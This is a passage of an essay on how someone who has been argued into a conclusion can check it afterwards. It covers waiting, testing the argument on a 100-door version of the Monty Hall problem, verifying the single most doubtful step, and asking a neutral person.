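Time should help a judge who has conceded too much. The children who had visited the police station returned to most of their original answers within a week of the cross-examination, and the AI that out-argued the elite debaters lost its advantage when held to human length and speed. But slowing a persuader down would make his true claims less persuasive too, and neither experiment gave anyone a written argument to review.

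Rereading would not be enough for the man at the three doors, because all four of his answers were true as he understood the questions. He would do better to try the same questions on a case where he can see the answer. With 100 doors, he picks one, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens 98 others to show goats. The questioner could again argue that the car is behind one of two identical closed doors, so the chances are even. But the host deliberately left one of the other 99 doors closed, and switching to it wins 99 times in 100. The man therefore knows that the argument is faulty, even if he can't yet say why.

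This test doesn't favour the belief he started with. A man who thinks switching makes no difference can use the same 100 doors to discover his mistake.

A judge can also ask someone else to check a step, which helps much more when most of the doubt is about one step than when it is spread evenly over many. If an argument has 14 independent steps, each 95% likely to be true, confirming one raises the chance that all of them are true from 49% to only 51%. The judge would have to confirm 12 steps to raise it above 90%. If instead one step is 60% likely to be true and the other 13 are each 99% likely, the chance starts at about 53%, and confirming the doubtful step raises it to 88%.

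The patient who has agreed that a drug has a "significant" effect has only one step to check. She can ask a pharmacist how many more patients recovered with the drug than without it. She shouldn't say which answer she hopes for, because a helpful person may look harder for evidence that supports it. If the difference is large, she was wrong about the drug and the questioner has helped her correct her mistake.

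Jurors must usually rely on what they hear in court, but in some courts they can pass the judge a note with a question for the witness. A juror who is unsure about the green car could ask what colour the street lamps were.
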